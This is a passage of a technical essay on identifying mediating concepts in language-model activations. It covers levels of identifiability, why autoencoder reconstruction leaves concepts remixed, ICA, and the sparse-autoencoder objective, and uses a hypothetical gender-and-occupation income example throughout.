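# Identifying mediating concepts: contrastive learning, autoencoding and prediction objectives

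## What it means to identify a mediating concept

A mediating concept is a hidden variable through which an input affects what a neural network does. A language model turns a text into long vectors of numbers, called activations, and computes its answer from them. The answer may depend on only two or three properties of the text, such as the gender and occupation of the person it describes. These properties are usually entangled in the activations, meaning that each property is spread over many numbers and each number depends on several properties. Identifying the mediating concepts means learning a map from the activations to a short list of variables, one per concept, with a mathematical guarantee that the map is correct.

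Identifying mediating concepts draws on two fields. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, has borrowed the word "mediator" from causal mediation analysis. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey that sorts interpretability research by type of mediator, criticizes the field for often leaving its basic causal units undefined. Causal representation learning contributes guarantees by studying the conditions under which an algorithm can recover the latent variables behind a set of data.

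### The income example

Goyal, Daumé and colleagues (2025) build their account in *Causal Differentiating Concepts* on one hypothetical case. A prompt gives a model a short biography and asks whether the person earns a six-figure salary. The model gives "yes" a high probability for lawyers and doctors and a low one for painters and teachers, whatever their gender. For occupations in the middle, such as accountants and lecturers, it gives "yes" a higher probability for men than for women. The six combinations of gender and occupation level therefore produce four classes of behaviour.

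| | Low-income occupation | Medium-income occupation | High-income occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | D: "yes" improbable | C: "yes" rather improbable | A: "yes" probable |
| Male | D: "yes" improbable | B: "yes" rather probable | A: "yes" probable |

Some notation. The input text is x, and g(x) stands for the activations the model computes from it. The behaviour class is c. A domain expert can draw up the classes, or an algorithm can find them by clustering the model's output probabilities. The mediating concepts are z, here the pair of gender and occupation level. What makes them mediators is a condition of conditional independence, c ⊥ x | z, which means

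p(c | x, z) = p(c | z).

Once z is fixed, the rest of the text provides no further information about the behaviour. For example, if gender and occupation level are the only mediators, two female accountants' biographies have the same chance of falling into any given class, even if one mentions a doctorate and the other a fondness for sailing.

A researcher observes g(x) and c but not z, and must learn an encoder τ whose output ẑ = τ(g(x)) corresponds to z.

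### Why mediation alone leaves the coordinates open

It would be convenient if the independence condition settled what ẑ has to be. It doesn't, and a little arithmetic shows why.

Write gender as G, with 0 for female and 1 for male, and occupation level as O, with 1, 2 and 3 for low, medium and high. A female accountant is z = (0, 2), a male accountant (1, 2), a female lawyer (0, 3). Now replace the two concepts by their sum and difference, u = (O + G, O − G). The female accountant becomes (2, 2), the male accountant (3, 1) and the female lawyer (3, 3). No information has gone missing, because half the sum of the two new numbers gives back O and half their difference gives back G. Whoever knows u knows z. So if x adds nothing to z, it adds nothing to u. The same holds for any invertible function a with u = a(z):

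p(c | x, u) = p(c | x, z) = p(c | z) = p(c | u).

Any invertible recombination of the mediating concepts therefore also passes the test for being a set of mediating concepts. But no one would recognise O + G as a concept. It equals 3 for both male accountants and female lawyers, even though these groups fall into different behaviour classes.

The condition also admits mediators that don't explain the behaviour. A layer's complete activations satisfy it, since the rest of the network computes the answer from them alone, but they contain far too much information to be an explanation. The behaviour class c also satisfies it, trivially, as its own mediator, but contains far too little. Limiting the number of dimensions helps rule out the complete activations but doesn't address recombination.

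Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability, that labels for dimensions are unstable if the objective tolerates remixing. For example, if one solution represents speech in one dimension and music in another, a different solution blends speech and music in both dimensions and scores exactly as well on the objective.

### Identifiability

Suppose that, with unlimited data, an encoder that outputs the true concepts z reaches the optimum of a training objective. An encoder that outputs h(z) may also reach the optimum for some functions h. If all such functions belong to a class H, the objective identifies the concepts up to H. A smaller H gives a stronger guarantee, and if H contains every invertible function, the guarantee is nearly useless for telling one concept from another.

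In statistics, a parameter is identifiable if different values of it always imply different distributions of the data. For learned representations, the definition applies to the encoder's output rather than to parameters, and uses the set of all minimisers of the expected loss rather than likelihoods. Identifiability is therefore a property of an objective together with its assumptions about the data and the model, so one good training run can't establish it. It also concerns the optimum under unlimited data, which real training only approaches.

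Perfect recovery, where H contains only the identity, is usually impossible. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023) explains why the scale of a variable can't be recovered. If an encoder stretches one latent variable in an invertible way, the unknown function from latent variables to observations can undo the stretching. The order of the variables is generally arbitrary too, when nothing in the data ranks them. For example, no data could show that gender is the first concept, or that men should have the higher number. These ambiguities are harmless because each learned dimension still represents one concept.

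### The levels

Four classes of transformation come up often. The table applies one member of each class to the income example and shows what happens to ẑ when only the person's gender changes. The block row adds a third variable, L, the length of the biography in sentences (here 4), which has no effect on the behaviour.

| Identified up to | A permitted ẑ | Female to male accountant | Female to male lawyer |
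|---|---|---|---|
| Any invertible function | (O + GO, G + O + GO) | (2, 2) → (4, 5) | (3, 3) → (6, 7) |
| Linear or affine map | (O + G, O − G) | (2, 2) → (3, 1) | (3, 3) → (4, 2) |
| Blocks {G, O} and {L} | (O + GO, G + O + GO, L) | (2, 2, 4) → (4, 5, 4) | (3, 3, 4) → (6, 7, 4) |
| Permutation and scaling | (10·O, −3·G) | (20, 0) → (20, −3) | (30, 0) → (30, −3) |

**Any invertible function.** Both learned numbers move when gender changes, and they move by different amounts for accountants and lawyers: (+2, +3) in one case and (+3, +4) in the other. This space therefore has no "gender direction", which is normal without further assumptions. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019) considers data generated from independent latent variables by an unknown invertible function, and notes that deep latent-variable models generally fail to identify those variables. It suggests restricting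 the function, for example to linear ones, or adding constraints on the distribution of the latent variables.

**Linear or affine maps.** Here ẑ = Az + b, where A is an invertible matrix and b is a constant shift, which is zero in the linear case. Both numbers still change with gender, but now always by (+1, −1), for accountants and lawyers alike. Gender therefore has a fixed direction in the learned space, though we don't know which direction it is. Any weighted sum of the true concepts is also a weighted sum of the learned ones, up to a constant. *Learning Causally Disentangled Representations via the Principle of Independent Causal Mechanisms* (2023) treats linear equivalence as falling short of disentanglement, because the learned representation is guaranteed to capture the true one but the linear map can still mix the variables.

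**Blocks.** Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, define block identification by dividing the latent variables into groups and requiring an invertible map from each true group to one learned group. In the table, a longer biography would change only the third number, and a change of gender or occupation would not affect it. Within the first block, any invertible map is allowed, including the nonlinear mixture in the first row. Neither a block result nor a linear result implies the other, because a linear result can still mix biography length into every dimension, and a block result can still transform the concepts within a group nonlinearly.

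**Permutation and scaling.** Each learned dimension is one concept in its own units. *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (2022) also allows a shift, writing the relation as ẑ = ΛΠz + c, where Π is a permutation matrix, Λ is an invertible diagonal matrix and c is a constant vector (unrelated to the behaviour class). In the table, Π swaps gender and occupation, Λ multiplies them by 10 and −3, and the shift is zero, so changing gender changes only the second number. Li and colleagues also give a slightly weaker definition that lets each concept pass through its own invertible function. For example, occupation levels 1, 2 and 3 might become 1, 8 and 27, which distorts the distances between levels but doesn't mix occupation with gender.

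### Right answers and repeatable answers

*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of "identifiable" in the literature. *Structural* identifiability means that every optimal encoder recovers the true latent variables, up to a transformation in a class H. *Statistical* identifiability means that any two optimal encoders agree with each other up to H, whether or not they recover the true latent variables.

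If H is closed under composition and inversion, as all the classes above are, the first guarantee implies the second. Let f and f′ be two optimal encoders, and let h and h′ in H map their outputs to the true concepts, so that h(f(x)) = z and h′(f′(x)) = z. Then f(x) = h⁻¹(h′(f′(x))). Since the composition h⁻¹∘h′ is also in H, the two encoders agree up to a transformation in H. Nelson and colleagues also prove an approximate version, in which two encoders that are each within δ of the true concepts are within 2Cδ of each other, where C bounds how much the transformations can stretch distances.

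The reverse does not hold because a procedure can make the same error every time. For example, if a straight line is fitted by least squares to data from a curve, every fit with enough data gives the same line, even though that line does not match the curve.

The income example has its own version. Put gender and occupation level on scales with mean zero and variance one, and let the two be correlated across the biographies. Then run principal component analysis, which looks for uncorrelated axes in order of how much they vary. For two such variables the answer is always their sum and their difference, apart from sign and scale. Every run returns the same two axes, so at the level of permutation and scaling the result is statistically identifiable. At that level it is structurally wrong, even though the procedure started from the concepts themselves. (Up to a linear map it is structurally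 right, which is why a claim of identifiability means little until it names its class.)

Agreement between runs is the easier of the two to measure because it needs no ground truth. Nelson and colleagues compared two separately trained copies of Pythia-160M, a small language model. The average distance between the two representations was 0.219 of the diameter of the space after the best one-to-one matching of dimensions, and 0.131 after the best linear map. For two copies of the image classifier ResNet-18, the figures were 0.382 and 0.175. Some of that drop is automatic, since a one-to-one matching is itself a linear map and the best linear map can't do worse. Still, the individual dimensions clearly don't match well from run to run. Distances like these also can't show whether either copy has a dimension for a particular concept, such as gender.

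The structural guarantees refer to a "true" z, but it is unclear what that would be inside a language model. In a simulation, the researcher specifies z, whereas for a trained network Goyal and colleagues have to assume that a high-level model of the behaviour exists, with concepts as its variables. Joshi and colleagues prefer a more modest reading, in which the true variables are reference points for stating what a given set of observations and interventions can distinguish. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, no analysis of those data will separate them, and it is not obvious that there is then any fact about "the sentiment variable" to find. This reading seems right, if incomplete. It also makes the structural guarantees more useful in practice, because they list the kinds of variation a dataset would need to contain.

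### Swapping one concept

The claim that a concept mediates a behaviour is causal, and the standard way to make it precise is the interchange intervention. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) defines the result of this intervention as the model's output for a base input when chosen variables are set to the values they would have under a source input.

If the base is a female accountant and the source is a male lawyer, swapping in the source's gender gives a male accountant and moves the behaviour from class C to class B. Swapping in the source's occupation level instead gives a female lawyer, which is class A. If the base is a female lawyer and the source is a male painter, swapping in the source's gender does not change the behaviour, because gender has no effect at the lawyer's occupation level. A concept can therefore mediate the behaviour for some inputs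 but not others.

Those swaps take place in the high-level model, which assumes that gender is a variable, whereas the network itself contains only activations. *PLOT* (2026), which deals with locating abstract variables inside networks, describes the equivalent swap on activations. At a chosen location in the network, the values of a chosen set of coordinates or features are overwritten with those from the source input, and the rest of the network then runs. When a concept is spread across many neurons, *Causal Abstraction* (2023) adds a change of coordinates. An invertible map takes the activations to a new space, the swap happens there, and the inverse map takes the result back.

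The swap works only if the coordinates separate the concepts. Suppose an analyst wants to turn the female accountant into a male one and has the affine solution ẑ = (O + G, O − G). The base is (2, 2) and a male accountant is (3, 1). The analyst believes the first dimension is gender, copies it from the male accountant, and gets (3, 2). This decodes to G = 0.5 and O = 2.5, a person halfway between female and male in an occupation halfway between medium and high. No biography in the data corresponds to this point, and the model's response to it is little evidence about the effect of gender. With the solution (10·O, −3·G), the analyst copies the second dimension, which changes (20, 0) to (20, −3), exactly the representation of the male accountant.

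### Which level is enough

The level of identification needed depends on the task. Joshi and colleagues propose minimum levels for three tasks. Binary classification needs only affine identification, because a straight boundary between two classes stays straight under an affine map. Steering, which changes activations to shift the model's behaviour, may need only the block that holds the concept to be identified. Editing one piece of knowledge needs the elements to be identified separately. They leave open which levels suffice in practice, so these minimums are best taken as reasoned guesses.

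By the same reasoning, an affine solution is enough for an auditor who only wants to predict which biographies will get a "yes". But an auditor who wants to report that gender affects the answer for accountants, or to remove that influence while leaving occupation alone, can't simply pick one dimension of that solution to interpret or edit.

An affine solution is still useful. For two concepts, it leaves six unknown numbers, four in the matrix and two in the shift. Without noise, three biographies with known gender and occupation level would determine them, provided the three don't lie on a line. But someone has to think of gender and occupation first. Goyal and colleagues object to supervised methods for this reason, arguing that they favour concepts people already know how to annotate, such as tense or pronoun use. A solution identified up to permutation and scaling would recover the concepts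 without labels, though a person must still look at examples to name each dimension.

### The objectives

Some training objectives shrink the class H more than others. Li and colleagues write a wide range of them in one form, as a task loss plus a weighted constraint. The task loss determines what information ẑ must keep, and the constraint determines its structure. The following are the main candidates for use on activations.

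- Reconstruction trains an encoder together with a decoder, so that the decoder can rebuild the activations from ẑ.
- Sparse reconstruction, the objective of sparse autoencoders, gives ẑ a large number of entries and penalises it for using more than a few of them on any one input.
- Prediction through a bottleneck keeps ẑ short and trains it so that a simple classifier can compute the behaviour class from it.
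- Contrastive learning trains the encoder to give related examples similar values of ẑ and to tell them apart from unrelated ones.
- Contrastive learning with a sparsity constraint requires that certain pairs of examples differ in only one or a few dimensions of ẑ; the method of Goyal and colleagues combines such a constraint with prediction of the behaviour class.

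## Why reconstruction alone does not identify concepts

An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks that learn to copy an input by way of a code. It is an obvious first thing to try on activations, since it needs no labels, no behaviour classes and no pairs of examples. For each text x in the training set:

1. The language model computes its activations g(x), a vector of perhaps several thousand numbers.
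2. The encoder τ turns this vector into a code ẑ = τ(g(x)), which has only a few dimensions.
3. The decoder ρ turns the code back into a vector of the original size, ρ(ẑ).
4. The squared error ‖g(x) − ρ(ẑ)‖² measures how far the copy is from the original.
5. Training adjusts τ and ρ to lower the average of this error.

A low reconstruction error shows that the code holds most of the information in the activations. But the error depends only on the reconstruction, and very different codes can produce the same reconstruction. A low error therefore doesn't show that a short code has the hoped-for format of one concept per dimension.

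### Remixing the code

Take any encoder τ and decoder ρ, and any invertible function h on the space of codes. Build a new encoder τ′ = h∘τ, which applies h after τ, and a new decoder ρ′ = ρ∘h⁻¹, which undoes h before applying ρ. For every input,

ρ′(τ′(g(x))) = ρ(h⁻¹(h(τ(g(x))))) = ρ(τ(g(x))).

The two autoencoders produce the same reconstruction of every input, so they have the same error. If τ happens to output occupation level and gender, (O, G), an encoder that outputs O + G and O − G achieves the same error.

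More data can't distinguish the original encoder and decoder from the transformed pair, because both pairs give the same reconstruction for every input. The only restriction on h is that the networks must be able to represent h∘τ and ρ∘h⁻¹. If the encoder and decoder are linear, h must be linear too, but deep networks allow almost any smooth h. The class H of permitted transformations for a deep autoencoder is therefore close to the class of all invertible functions, which is the weakest level of identification.

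### Two Gaussian concepts, rotated by 45 degrees

One natural response is to put more requirements on the code, for example that its dimensions be statistically independent and follow a fixed distribution. A variational autoencoder (VAE) comes close to this. Its encoder outputs a distribution over possible codes for each input, and its loss penalizes these distributions for straying from a chosen one, called the prior. The usual prior is the standard Gaussian, in which the dimensions are independent and each has a bell-shaped distribution with mean zero and variance one.

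Suppose the true concepts meet this demand perfectly. Let z₁ be the seniority of the person in a biography and z₂ the formality of the prose, and let them be independent standard Gaussians. Now rotate them by 45 degrees:

u₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2,  u₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2.

Both new variables have mean zero and variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Their covariance is (Var z₁ − Var z₂)/2 = 0, and for jointly Gaussian variables zero covariance implies independence. So u has the same distribution as z and fits the prior equally well. The reconstruction error is also the same, because the decoder can undo the rotation.

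Each concept nevertheless changes both dimensions of the code. Starting at (0, 0), u moves to (0.71, 0.71) with one extra unit of seniority and to (−0.71, 0.71) with one extra unit of formality. Rotation by any angle, not just 45 degrees, preserves the density of z, because the density depends only on the squared distance from the origin, z₁² + z₂².

Statisticians encountered this problem in factor analysis long before deep learning, and they call it factor rotation. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, explain it by counting. Means and covariances completely determine a Gaussian distribution. Ten measured variables have 55 distinct variances and covariances, but the matrix that mixes ten concepts into ten measurements has 100 unknown entries, so the data can't determine them all.

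### Why another prior doesn't help

It's tempting to blame the Gaussian, which is unusually symmetric. If z₁ and z₂ were independent and uniform, their joint density would fill a square, and rotating the square by 45 degrees would give a visibly different shape. But the remixing doesn't have to be a plain rotation. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, give a construction that works for any independent concepts with a density:

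1. Replace each concept by its percentile, which makes it uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Turn each percentile into the matching value of a standard Gaussian.
3. Rotate the Gaussians.
4. Turn the results back into percentiles, and the percentiles back into the original units.

In symbols, f(z) = F⁻¹(Φ(A·Φ⁻¹(F(z)))), where F maps each concept to its percentile, Φ maps each standard Gaussian value to its percentile, and A is the rotation. Every step is invertible. The rotation leaves the Gaussians independent and standard, so reversing the other steps restores the original distribution exactly. The three cases below use a rotation of 45 degrees and give the concepts as percentiles.

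| True concepts | As Gaussians | Rotated | Back to percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.50, 0.50) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.50, 0.50) |
| (0.84, 0.50) | (0.99, 0) | (0.70, 0.70) | (0.76, 0.76) |
| (0.50, 0.84) | (0, 0.99) | (−0.70, 0.70) | (0.24, 0.76) |

Changing either concept alone changes both output dimensions. A VAE with the correct non-Gaussian prior would therefore still have an entangled solution that explains the data equally well. So would VAE variants that also penalize statistical dependence between dimensions, since the dimensions of f(z) are exactly independent.

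Reconstruction alone doesn't identify discrete concepts either, although the construction doesn't cover them because they have no density. Suppose the six combinations of two genders and three occupation levels are equally common. Then any reshuffling of the six leaves their distribution unchanged, but only 12 of the 720 possible reshufflings keep gender and occupation level in separate dimensions.

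(The loss of a practical VAE is only a bound on how well the model explains the data, and the encoder usually has a restricted form, which can make some rotations cheaper than others. That preference comes from the architecture. It helps only if the true concepts happen to line up with it.)

### The impossibility results

The original result comes from independent component analysis (ICA), the problem of recovering independent sources from mixtures of them. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that if the mixing function is unrestricted, there are always infinitely many solutions. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022) credits them with two ways to construct wrong solutions, one of which uses maps that mix the coordinates but preserve the distribution, as the percentile construction does.

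The other recipe, the Darmois construction, starts from the observed variables instead of the true sources. Given two observed variables x₁ and x₂, it defines y₁ as the percentile of x₁ among all examples, and y₂ as the percentile of x₂ among examples with the same x₁. Whatever the value of x₁, y₂ is uniform, so y₁ and y₂ are independent. But y₁ is only x₁ on a new scale. Applied to activations, the construction would make any neuron an "independent component" if the analyst listed it first. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) points out that the order of the variables is arbitrary, so another order gives another solution.

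Locatello and colleagues proved that this problem also applies to disentanglement. If two or more independent concepts z have a density, infinitely many functions f preserve their distribution while making every output depend on every concept almost everywhere. A model with concepts z and some decoder generates the same data as a model with concepts f(z) and a decoder that first undoes f. A method that uses only the data therefore returns the same representation for both models. If that representation is disentangled with respect to z, it is entangled with respect to f(z), so the method fails for at least one of the models. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that this holds even with infinite data.

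The theorem covers arbitrary data, but real data have structure, which Locatello and colleagues acknowledge may favour the right solution if the method has a suitable bias. They tested whether existing methods had such a bias by training more than 12,000 models with six VAE variants on seven image datasets. The choice of variant explained only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Variant and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. Reconstruction error and similar label-free scores did not reliably identify the good runs. These results would be expected if many solutions fit the objective equally well and the random starting point determined which one a run reached, though imperfect optimisation could produce the same pattern.

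### Linear mixing and non-Gaussian sources

In one classical case of ICA, the sources are identifiable up to order, sign and scale. In this case, the observations are a linear mixture x = As of independent sources s, with an invertible matrix A and at most one Gaussian source.

In the uniform example, two independent sources with variance one each range from −1.73 to 1.73. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives new coordinates, u₁ and u₂, that are uncorrelated but no longer independent. When u₁ is at its maximum of 2.45, the sources must be at z₁ = 1.73 and z₂ = −1.73, so u₂ must be zero. Requiring independence therefore rules out this rotation, which it could not do for Gaussian sources.

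ICA algorithms usually begin by whitening the data, which means transforming them so that the dimensions are uncorrelated and each has variance one. After that, only a rotation is unknown. To find it, many algorithms look for the directions in which the data are least Gaussian. Hyvärinen and colleagues justify this with the central limit theorem, which implies, roughly, that a sum of independent variables is closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves. For example, excess kurtosis, a measure of the weight of a distribution's tails, is zero for a Gaussian, −1.2 for a uniform variable and −0.6 for the 45-degree mixture of two uniform variables.

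Non-Gaussianity does not help once the mixing can be nonlinear, because step 4 of the percentile construction gives the mixed dimensions the same individual distributions as the sources. ICA also assumes that the concepts are independent, which may not hold. If men are lawyers more often than women in a set of biographies, gender and occupation level are correlated there, and ICA is not guaranteed to find them even when the mixing is linear.

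### A general rule

These cases fit a general pattern, which Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, state as an "intersection theorem". They describe a method by two classes of assumptions, one about the distribution of the concepts and one about the mixing that turns concepts into activations. A remixing τ of the concepts (their τ is unrelated to the encoder above) can go unnoticed only if it passes two tests:

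- The remixed concepts still have a distribution that the assumptions allow.
- Some allowed mixing function produces the original activations from the remixed concepts.

If every τ that passes both tests belongs to a group G, such as the reorderings, then the concepts are identifiable up to G. For noiseless mixing, the second test is whether τ equals g⁻¹∘g′ for two allowed mixing functions g and g′. The theorem's other technical conditions are mainly that the concept distributions cover the whole concept space and that the mixing is continuous and one-to-one. The theorem also holds with some kinds of noise, including added Gaussian noise with a known covariance.

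| Assumed about the concepts | Assumed about the mixing | Remixings that pass both tests |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Invertible | All invertible functions |
| Independent, variance one | Invertible | A huge class, including the percentile construction |
| Nothing | Linear, invertible | All invertible linear maps |
| Independent, variance one | Linear, invertible | All rotations and reflections |
| Independent, variance one, at most one Gaussian | Linear, invertible | Reorderings and sign flips |

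In the fourth row, all rotations survive because the class of allowed distributions still contains the Gaussian. Excluding it gives the fifth row, the classical ICA result. (Squires and Ravikumar list only reorderings there, but flipping the sign of a concept passes both tests too.)

The rule separates what an objective rewards from what the assumptions exclude. Plain reconstruction corresponds to the first row, and a bigger network, a longer training run or a lower error does not change that. Moving beyond the first row requires an assumption about the concepts or the mixing, or observations of something besides the activations. Sparse autoencoders, for example, add the assumption that few concepts are active at once.

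### An observed auxiliary variable

Nonlinear mixing becomes tractable if each example comes with an additional observed variable, such as a time stamp, an environment index or a class label. *Probing the Robustness of Independent Mechanism Analysis for Representation Learning* (2022) states that the sources must be independent given this variable and that their distributions must change with it.

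The rotated Gaussians show how this helps. Suppose the biographies come from a company website, where seniority and formality both have variance one, and a networking site, where seniority has variance four and formality still has variance one. The 45-degree rotation keeps u₁ and u₂ independent on the company website. On the networking site, their covariance is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5 and their correlation is 0.6, so the rotated code fails the independence requirement. Few remixings can preserve independence in every group at once, as the requirement demands.

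*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* builds this into a VAE by letting the prior depend on the auxiliary variable. According to *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022), this guarantees that the sources are recovered up to reordering and a separate invertible function for each source. This guarantee is much stronger than any that plain reconstruction offers. It requires an auxiliary variable with enough distinct values, and source distributions that vary enough across those values. With real text, it is also hard to check that the concepts are independent within each group, because the concepts are unobserved.

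### ICA after training

Nelson and colleagues instead restrict the decoder. The remixing argument relies on a decoder that can undo any h, however badly h stretches the space of codes. If the decoder must nearly preserve distances, h must be close to a rigid motion (a rotation, reflection or shift). After training, one can then run ICA on the code to look for the right rotation.

Suppose the decoder stretches or shrinks small distances by at most a factor of 1 + L. If the network's outputs are identifiable, two optimal encoders agree up to a rigid motion and an error of at most c·√(2L + L²)·Δ, where c and Δ don't depend on the model. This bound tightens slowly, since reducing L from 0.1 to 0.01 only reduces the square root from 0.46 to 0.14.

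To recover the true concepts, rather than only get agreement between runs, Nelson and colleagues also assume that the concepts are independent and non-Gaussian, that the reconstruction is perfect, and that the process that generates the data from the concepts nearly preserves distances as well. For language-model activations, the last condition would mean that a given change in seniority moves the activations about the same distance however formal the prose is, and in a direction roughly perpendicular to the direction for formality. It is unclear how often this holds, even approximately. Nelson and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that the distance conditions are difficult to test.

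Their experiments give mixed support. On four image datasets with known factors, the average modularity score (how far each learned dimension encodes a single factor) was 0.39 for ordinary autoencoders and 0.65 with ICA added. The β-VAE, a VAE with a heavier penalty on the code, scored 0.59. Because ICA is an invertible linear map here, it improved the axes without changing the autoencoder's reconstruction error, which is the remixing argument in reverse. With ICA, modularity rose from 0.34 to 0.79 on Shapes3D, a set of simple synthetic scenes, but only from 0.42 to 0.44 on photographs of a real robot arm. The researchers also used the true factors to choose the training settings, so these are best-case figures.

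The choice of axes mattered in a test on cell microscopy. Nelson and colleagues trained classifiers on the code of OpenPhenom, a large autoencoder for cell images, to tell cells with a disrupted gene from normal ones on unseen plates. For the gene MTOR, the area under the ROC curve (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.663 on the raw code, 0.690 after whitening, and 0.705 after whitening and ICA. Whitening followed by a random rotation gave 0.679. A rotation neither adds nor removes information, so the difference between 0.679 and 0.705 comes from the choice of axes. The classifiers were decision trees, which split on one dimension at a time and so benefit when one dimension carries the relevant signal.

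The result for a language model is weaker. Between the two copies of Pythia-160M, ICA reduced the average distance only from 0.219 to 0.202, while the best rigid map, fitted with access to both copies, reached 0.150. ICA closed about a quarter of the gap, compared with 40% for ResNet-18 and nearly 60% for one pair of masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of their input. For now, ICA seems worth trying on a code because it takes little compute, but it may not undo most of the mixing in a language model.

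### A short code keeps the wrong things

So far, the code has contained the right concepts but mixed them incorrectly. A short code may also leave them out. Activations contain a lot of information about a text, and a code with two or three dimensions has to drop most of it. Minimizing squared error favors the information that accounts for the most variance, which may not include the concepts.

Suppose the activations encode four independent properties of a biography in perpendicular directions: its length with variance 9, its topic with variance 4, the person's occupation level with variance 1 and their gender with variance 0.25. Occupation level and gender determine the answer to the income question. A two-dimensional linear autoencoder keeps length and topic instead, because this leaves an error of 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, while keeping occupation level and gender would leave an error of 9 + 4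 = 13. A property's variance in the activations does not reliably indicate its influence on the answer, since later layers can multiply a small signal by a large weight or ignore a large signal.

A wider code would keep all four properties, but the remixing problem would return, with length and topic now mixed in too.

Cao (2026), in *When Reconstruction Is Not Enough*, proves a general version of this problem that is not limited to squared error. In the paper's medical setting, a researcher compresses a patient's record W into a representation φ(W) and uses it to adjust for confounding when estimating how much of a treatment's effect on an outcome passes through an intermediate variable. Cao calls a training objective "covariate-only" if its value depends only on the distribution of W. Reconstruction objectives and contrastive losses defined on W alone are both covariate-only.

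Proposition 2 of the paper takes any φ that loses some information about W. It constructs three possible worlds with the same distribution of patient records:

- In one world, treatment, intermediate variable and outcome do not depend on the lost information, so φ is sufficient.
- In another, the lost information affects all three, and adjusting for φ gives the wrong average outcome under treatment.
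- In the remaining world, treatment is random but the lost information affects the intermediate variable and the outcome. The true indirect effect is 1, and adjusting for φ gives a larger number.

A covariate-only objective has the same value at φ in all three worlds, so no rule based on that value can distinguish a sufficient representation from an insufficient one. Only representations that keep all the information in W are sufficient in every world, and these don't compress W.

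The proposition concerns confounders in causal mediation analysis, where the mediator is a measured variable such as early weight loss. It is not a theorem about finding hidden mediators in a network, but the core of its argument easily extends to that problem. Suppose we cut a language model at some layer, keep the lower part, and attach two different upper parts to make two models. One model's answers depend on occupation and gender, and the other's depend on length and topic. The activations at the cut are identical in both models, so an autoencoder trained on them is identical too. A two-dimensional code can't capture all four properties, so it can't work for both models. A contrastive loss that treats two paraphrases of a biography as a positive pair has the same limitation if the rule for forming pairs doesn't use the model's behaviour.

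Cao also simulated the medical version, with a diagnosis that affects one patient in ten. The records were the same in every scenario, so one VAE had the same reconstruction loss, 18.55, in all of them. With 3,000 patients, the bias in the estimated indirect effect was −0.001 when the diagnosis was irrelevant to treatment and outcome, 0.186 when it was a moderate confounder and 0.491 when it was a strong one. In the moderate case, the 95% intervals contained the true value 1.5% of the time. A VAE that reconstructed the records much less accurately, with a loss of 31.00, had a smaller bias in that case, 0.076. Adding the diagnosis and two laboratory values to the representation by hand raised coverage to 96.5%.

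A test that used the treatment and outcome data did detect the missing diagnosis. Cao checked whether models of these variables predicted better with the full record added to φ(W). With 3,000 patients, the test flagged the representation in every run with a moderate confounder and in none where the diagnosis was irrelevant. The equivalent test for a language model would check whether adding the full activations to ẑ improves prediction of the behaviour class. An improvement would show that ẑ lacks something the behaviour depends on. If prediction did not improve, that would be weaker evidence that nothing is missing, since the predictor might be too crude to use the extra information. The test would also not detect remixing, because a flexible enough predictor does exactly as well with h(ẑ) as with ẑ.

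## What sparsity adds in sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) also learns by reconstructing activations, but its code is usually several times longer than the activation vector, and only a few entries may be non-zero for any one input. This sparsity helps with identification because most ways of remixing the entries turn a code with few non-zero entries into one with many. Under strict conditions, sparsity rules out every remixing except reordering and rescaling. SAEs trained on language models probably don't meet those conditions, and two training runs often learn different features.

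### The objective

The motivation for SAEs is a hypothesis called superposition, which holds that a network represents many more properties than it has dimensions. If only a few of these are present at a time, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, a long sparse code can represent an activation without using every coordinate. The usual SAE consists of two equations:

ẑ = σ(W(g(x) − b))

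ĝ(x) = Dẑ + b

The matrix W computes a score for each of K features, and σ sets most of the scores to zero. The columns d₁, …, d_K of the dictionary D are directions in activation space. The reconstruction ĝ(x) is the sum of the active directions, each multiplied by its entry of ẑ, plus a constant vector b. The set of active features is called the support. A small SAE might have 4,096 features for activations with 768 dimensions, with 40 active at a time.

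There are two common choices of σ. ReLU sets negative scores to zero, and training then minimises

‖g(x) − ĝ(x)‖² + λ‖ẑ‖₁,

where ‖ẑ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries and λ is the weight of the penalty. It would be more direct to count the non-zero entries. But as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability, point out, the derivative of a count is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't use it.

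Halving every entry and doubling the length of every direction would halve the L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction, so training normally fixes the length of each direction at one. The penalty also makes the entries too small. If a single feature accounts for an activation with coefficient a, the loss (a − c)² + λc is smallest at c = a − λ/2.

TopK instead keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero. It needs no sparsity penalty, so training minimises the squared error, usually with a small extra term to revive features that never activate.

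Apart from the encoder, this is the classical problem of dictionary learning, which is to find a dictionary D and codes z that minimise ‖g(x) − Dz‖ with at most k non-zero entries in each code. Classical algorithms search for the best code separately for each example. An SAE trains one encoder to compute every code in a single pass, so it can process billions of tokens (words or parts of words). *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) treats SAEs as estimators for the classical problem, which allows it to use the theory of dictionary learning.

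### Remixings that sparsity excludes

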